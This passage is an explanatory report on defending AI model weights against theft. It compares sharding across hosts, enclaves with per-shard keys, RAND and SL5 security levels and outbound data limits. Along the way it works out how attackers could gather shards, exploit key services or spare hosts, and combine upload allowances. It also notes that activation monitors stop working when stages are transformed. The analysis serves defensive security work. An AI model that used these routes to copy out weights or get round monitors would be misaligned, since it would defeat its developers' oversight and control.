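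The last row matters most in fully sharded training, where every host receives every layer. An intruder who breaks one enclave would get the whole model during the next training step, even if each stored shard has its own key. If the links aren't encrypted, someone listening on the network could get it without breaking an enclave. The same applies to reinforcement-learning updates that send all the weights to every host. Separate keys therefore make sense only for layouts that already keep each host's weights apart, such as pipeline parallelism during normal service.

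Links that carry only activations reveal less, but they still need encryption. Activations contain information about customers' text, and a thief can use a stage's inputs and outputs to train a replacement for it. Each enclave should check the receiving enclave's attestation before sending activations, or an intruder could insert a fake stage into the pipeline.

### The cost of running it

With separate keys, an operator has to trust more machines, starting with the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over an administrator's cloud account, finds the encrypted weights in storage and edits the key service's rules to allow decryption. Using 18 keys instead of one wouldn't stop this if the same administrator controlled them all. The operator could divide the keys among several administrators, but then several people would have to be available when something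 goes wrong.

A key service outside the cloud provider's control would prevent that attack. The operator would have to build it securely, connect it over an external network and make sure it checks attestations correctly. The service could instead run inside an enclave, so that keys never leave protected memory. Some current enclaves have no permanent storage, so the service would have to stay on continuously or lose its keys.

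The computers that build the enclave software also become targets, because an attacker who can add code there could have it run inside every enclave, with access to every shard. An attacker can also start an old enclave version with a known flaw, if the key service still accepts it, and use the flaw to get the weights. With separate keys, the operator has to withdraw the old version's permission for every shard.

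Failures are also harder to handle. When one of 18 hosts breaks down, its replica can't work normally until another host takes over the missing shard. A spare host that can replace any of them needs permission to get any of the 18 keys, though preferably only one at a time. An intruder who had broken the enclave on a spare could keep each shard it received, and about 63 random replacements would be enough to collect all 18. Reserving a spare for each shard would prevent this but double the number of hosts.

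Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline for especially dangerous models and connecting it only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. That works well if hosts rarely restart. In a large service, hosts fail at unpredictable times, and each one would have to wait for a person or an automatic system to reconnect the key service.

Load balancing conflicts most directly with limiting each host to its own share of the weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 14,848 routed experts. If a load balancer can put any of them on any host, the operator must either give each expert its own key or move experts in large groups. Each move also gives another host permission to decrypt those weights, and revoking it later doesn't erase a stolen copy.

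The operator could limit this by allowing each host to load only a fixed set of experts. For example, a host that runs 16 experts per layer might have permission to load 48. The load balancer could still choose among those, but however often experts moved, the host would never have had more than about 21% of the model. This would reduce efficiency somewhat, because a busy expert could move only to hosts with permission to load it. The operator could also use the key service's log to see how much of the model each host had ever been able to read, which is hard to reconstruct from an ordinary cluster's records.

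### Weights that nobody can inspect

Preventing anyone from getting a complete set of weights also makes the model harder to control. Long and colleagues warn that UPM could stop investigators from inspecting or disabling a model's weights. Someone could host a harmful AI service on such a network with little fear that the authorities would analyse it or take it down. Researchers would also find it harder to run safety evaluations that look for suspicious patterns in the model's activations.

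When many independent people run a model together, none of them can shut it down alone, a related difficulty that Long calls the "No-Off Problem". He argues that such networks would still reduce the overall risk from advanced AI, because more people could see and influence what happens. This argument is harder to apply to UPM, which keeps the weights secret from the participants. Long and colleagues suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behaviour, enforce rules for its use and publish the results.

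A company that runs UPM on its own hosts could still turn the model off, or copy all the stages in the time between two transforms and inspect them. A detector that monitors the activations between stages for warning signs would stop working after the next transform, unless the operator also applied the transform to it. The host running the detector would then know the transforms, so it would need as much protection as the stages.

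Confidential computing can create the same problem for a model's owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention that the owner of a very dangerous model might want to keep the weights inside enclaves from the start of training, so that even its own staff can't read them directly. Safety researchers would then have to run their tools inside an enclave too. Someone would have to check each tool's code for leaks before the key service accepted it, so researchers would have to wait to try a new method.

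## What security guidance says about copies, enclaves and outbound limits

Published guidance on protecting weights is based on expert judgement, not on data about how many thefts each measure prevents. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked for leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

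RAND combined expert advice with published material and described five security levels, one for each class of attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop most professionals looking for an easy target. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, level 4 most operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought the level 3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND looked for compromises, so some recommendations in the report may not have had every expert's support.

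### Fewer copies, in fewer places

RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of systems with access controls and monitoring. This advice first appears at level 2, because many other controls depend on knowing where the weights are. One forgotten copy on a badly protected machine can make the protection of all the others irrelevant. At level 2, developers keep weights on servers, never on laptops, and either prevent stray copies or regularly search for them.

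Level 3 allows weights to be stored in only a few centrally managed locations, which may hold separate copies for training, research and production. Making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive, and no more than 20 people are able to make one.

Spreading shards over many hosts doesn't break these rules, because RAND counts copies and locations, not hosts. A replica split across 18 hosts is still one copy. At level 4, RAND allows the protected area to be a single device or a whole data center, so all 18 hosts can sit inside one protected area. RAND applies its rules to whatever crosses the boundary of that area.

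Splitting makes the rules more work to follow, since the operator has to control and monitor 18 machines instead of one. Under Level 3, developers should also use as little outside code as possible in any program that can read the weights. But a service that spans several hosts needs extra software to start programs, pass messages and move data between machines, and flaws in that kind of software let intruders spread in vLLM and Ray clusters.

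The advice on copies is most useful against full checkpoints that operators leave on hosts meant to hold only a shard, because one such checkpoint can undo the benefit of splitting. A later RAND table of controls for model weights recommends regular backups in secure locations, isolated storage and a central inventory of models. Each backup is another copy, so it needs the same care and belongs in that inventory.

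In a brief discussion of partial theft, RAND also warns that 25% of a mixture-of-experts model might already give a thief dangerous capabilities, but it doubts that 1% would be useful. The pruning experiments suggest that the danger depends heavily on which 25% the thief gets.

### One facility for every system that reads the weights

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve security level 5. A group called the SL5 Task Force is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out as a first draft in March, after nine months of workshops and research with AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new chips. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, says the work is urgent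 because, without a special effort, AI systems will probably be able to automate AI research before any company reaches level 5.

The draft puts every system that needs direct access to the weights inside a "weight enclave", which here means a group of machines in one physical facility, not an isolated area inside a processor. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal workings all happen there, using only software that the company has tested and signed. The enclave sits inside a larger network that has no connection to the internet. The design therefore suits a model that a company uses internally, especially for automated AI research, and doesn't cover a public service.

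All the hosts that share a replica would normally be in the same enclave, so the strongest boundary surrounds the complete set of shards. A company may have several enclaves in different facilities but may not connect them directly by network. Anything too large for an enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Under these rules, an operator couldn't practically run a model with its pipeline stages split between two buildings to keep any single break-in from reaching them all. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rules might also make it infeasible to train a model across several sites.

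Under the draft, each GPU or similar processor inside the enclave would control which memory the host can read, and the host couldn't override this. The processors would check one another's identity before exchanging data and encrypt the links between them, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic left outside their design. If all this worked, an intruder with full control of a host's operating system wouldn't get even that host's shard.

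According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depends on a secure area in the host's main processor, and commercial designs don't try to resist physical attacks. A compromised host might also combine several approved operations in an order that leaks data. Until chipmakers solve these problems, an intruder who defeats the protection on one host could still get that host's shard of the weights, though separate keys for each shard could limit the loss.

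None of this guidance recommends splitting weights across hosts as a defence. The measure doesn't appear in RAND's overviews of all five levels, its later table or the SL5 draft. The draft mentions "split-knowledge mechanisms", but these divide the authority to approve an operation between people and don't split the weights. The omission isn't evidence for or against splitting.

### Limiting how much data can leave

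A thief who has collected the weights still has to get them out of the data center. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes the principle behind limiting outbound data: if only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network, whatever method they used. The limit works even if the operator never notices the break-in.

RAND introduces limits on outbound data at level 3, as one of several ways to let researchers run their own programs on the weights. It suggests that such a system's total output per year should be less than 1% of the size of the weights. At level 4, hardware enforces a limit on every connection between the protected area and the outside world, for example through cables that can carry only so much data. RAND's example is 5% of the size of the weights per year, though it calls for more research on the right figure. The SL5 draft also requires a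 hardware limit at the edge of the weight enclave but doesn't specify a number.

Sharding doesn't change how many bytes make up a complete copy. Suppose a 1 TB model is split evenly across 18 hosts, about 56 GB each, and the operator limits the cluster's total outbound traffic to 1 GB a day. A thief needs 1,000 days to send out the whole model, whether it all leaves from one host or each host sends its own shard.

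If the operator allows each host to send 1 GB a day but sets no limit for the cluster, a thief who controls all 18 hosts can send 18 GB a day and finish stealing the weights in 56 days. With ten replicas on 180 hosts, a thief who controls every host needs less than six days.

| Limit | Hosts the thief controls | Data that can leave per day | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB a day for the cluster | 1, with access to the full model | 1 GB | 1,000 days |
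| 1 GB a day for the cluster | 18, with one shard each | 1 GB | 1,000 days |
| 1 GB a day for each host | 1, with access to the full model | 1 GB | 1,000 days |
| 1 GB a day for each host | 18, with one shard each | 18 GB | 56 days |
| 1 GB a day for each host | 180, in ten replicas | 180 GB | 5.6 days |

The theft is faster in the last two rows because the thief can use the allowances of several compromised hosts, not because the model is split. A thief who found the full model on one host could copy pieces of it to the others and send them out from there too. Limits on individual hosts are safe only if they add up to an acceptable total. If the operator divided the 1 GB among the 18 hosts, each could send about 56 MB a day, and a thief with one host would need 1,000 days to send out that host's shard.

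The same problem affects per-person limits. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could receive 1 GB of output a month, with a maximum of, say, 50 accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to leak a 1 TB model, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months. Together, the accounts could receive 600 GB a year, far more than the 10 GB that RAND's 1% limit would allow, so the operator would have to enforce a limit on the total as well as the individual quotas.

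Outbound limits at separate data centers can add up in this way too. RAND allows several protected areas, each with its own copy of the weights. If ten of them each let out 5% of the model's size per year, a thief with access to all ten could get half the model in a year by taking different shards from each. Keeping copies in fewer places therefore also reduces the total that can leave.

The limit on outbound data has to go around all the machines that exchange weights or activations, as it does in the SL5 draft. A tight limit between hosts wouldn't work, because hosts that share a model exchange too much data. One reinforcement-learning update of Kimi K2 sent about 490 GB to each host, which would take 16 months at 1 GB a day.

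### Choosing the limit

Sharding matters if a thief would settle for part of the model. Under RAND's 5% limit, sending out the whole 1 TB model would take 20 years, but sending out one 56 GB shard would take only about 13 months. Losing one shard that soon may be acceptable, because one of 18 shards would almost certainly not work as a model. A developer who considers a quarter of the model dangerous should calculate the time needed to send out a quarter, which is five years under this limit.

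The size of the weights on disk also overstates how much data a thief has to send. RAND points out that a thief might copy only four bits of each weight and still get a model that works well, so it advises operators to assume that the weights are at least ten times smaller than their size on disk. Even that margin may be too small, since Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that compression could shrink the amount a thief has to send by 16 to 100 times.

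A public service has to send answers to customers, so it can't set its outbound limit arbitrarily low. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate users and still fail to stop thieves.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that a public service could operate under a strict upload limit. The argument starts from a rule of thumb that developers train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. If customers wanted vastly more text than that from the company's best model, it would usually make sense for the company to spend more on training a better one. The text a model produces over its lifetime may therefore not be enormously larger than the model itself.

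Suppose a model with one trillion parameters, taking up 1 TB, produces 20 trillion tokens over its lifetime. At about four bytes per token, that is 80 TB of text, 80 times the size of the weights. But the operator could keep copies of a weaker model, which it doesn't mind losing, both inside and outside the protected area. The strong model would then send only the information needed to correct the weaker model's predictions. In Redwood Research's optimistic case, this takes 0.1 bits per token, which brings the total down to 250 GB, a quarter of the size of the weights.

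*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests limiting outbound data further by having the strongest model answer only very short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full reply. Operators can also keep a model's intermediate reasoning inside the protected area and send out only the final answer.

Redwood Research's author estimates a 25% chance or so that outbound limits can cheaply prevent theft over the network, and about a 60% chance that they are at least a useful line of defence. These are personal estimates, and the author claims no expertise in security. The argument applies mainly to a company's best model, because a smaller, cheaper model may produce text that takes up far more data than the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues say that operators need other controls if a model isn't much larger than the data it has to send out.

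Outbound limits don't stop an intruder from using the model inside the data center, or someone with physical access from carrying the weights out on a disk. The SL5 draft creates some opportunity for physical theft because it requires companies to move large amounts of data on physical media. It therefore requires two people to authorise critical operations involving the weights.

There is little public evidence about which developers use outbound limits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* cites a 2025 Anthropic publication on the subject, but the citation doesn't show how much data Anthropic lets out or which systems any limit covers. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, though Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.
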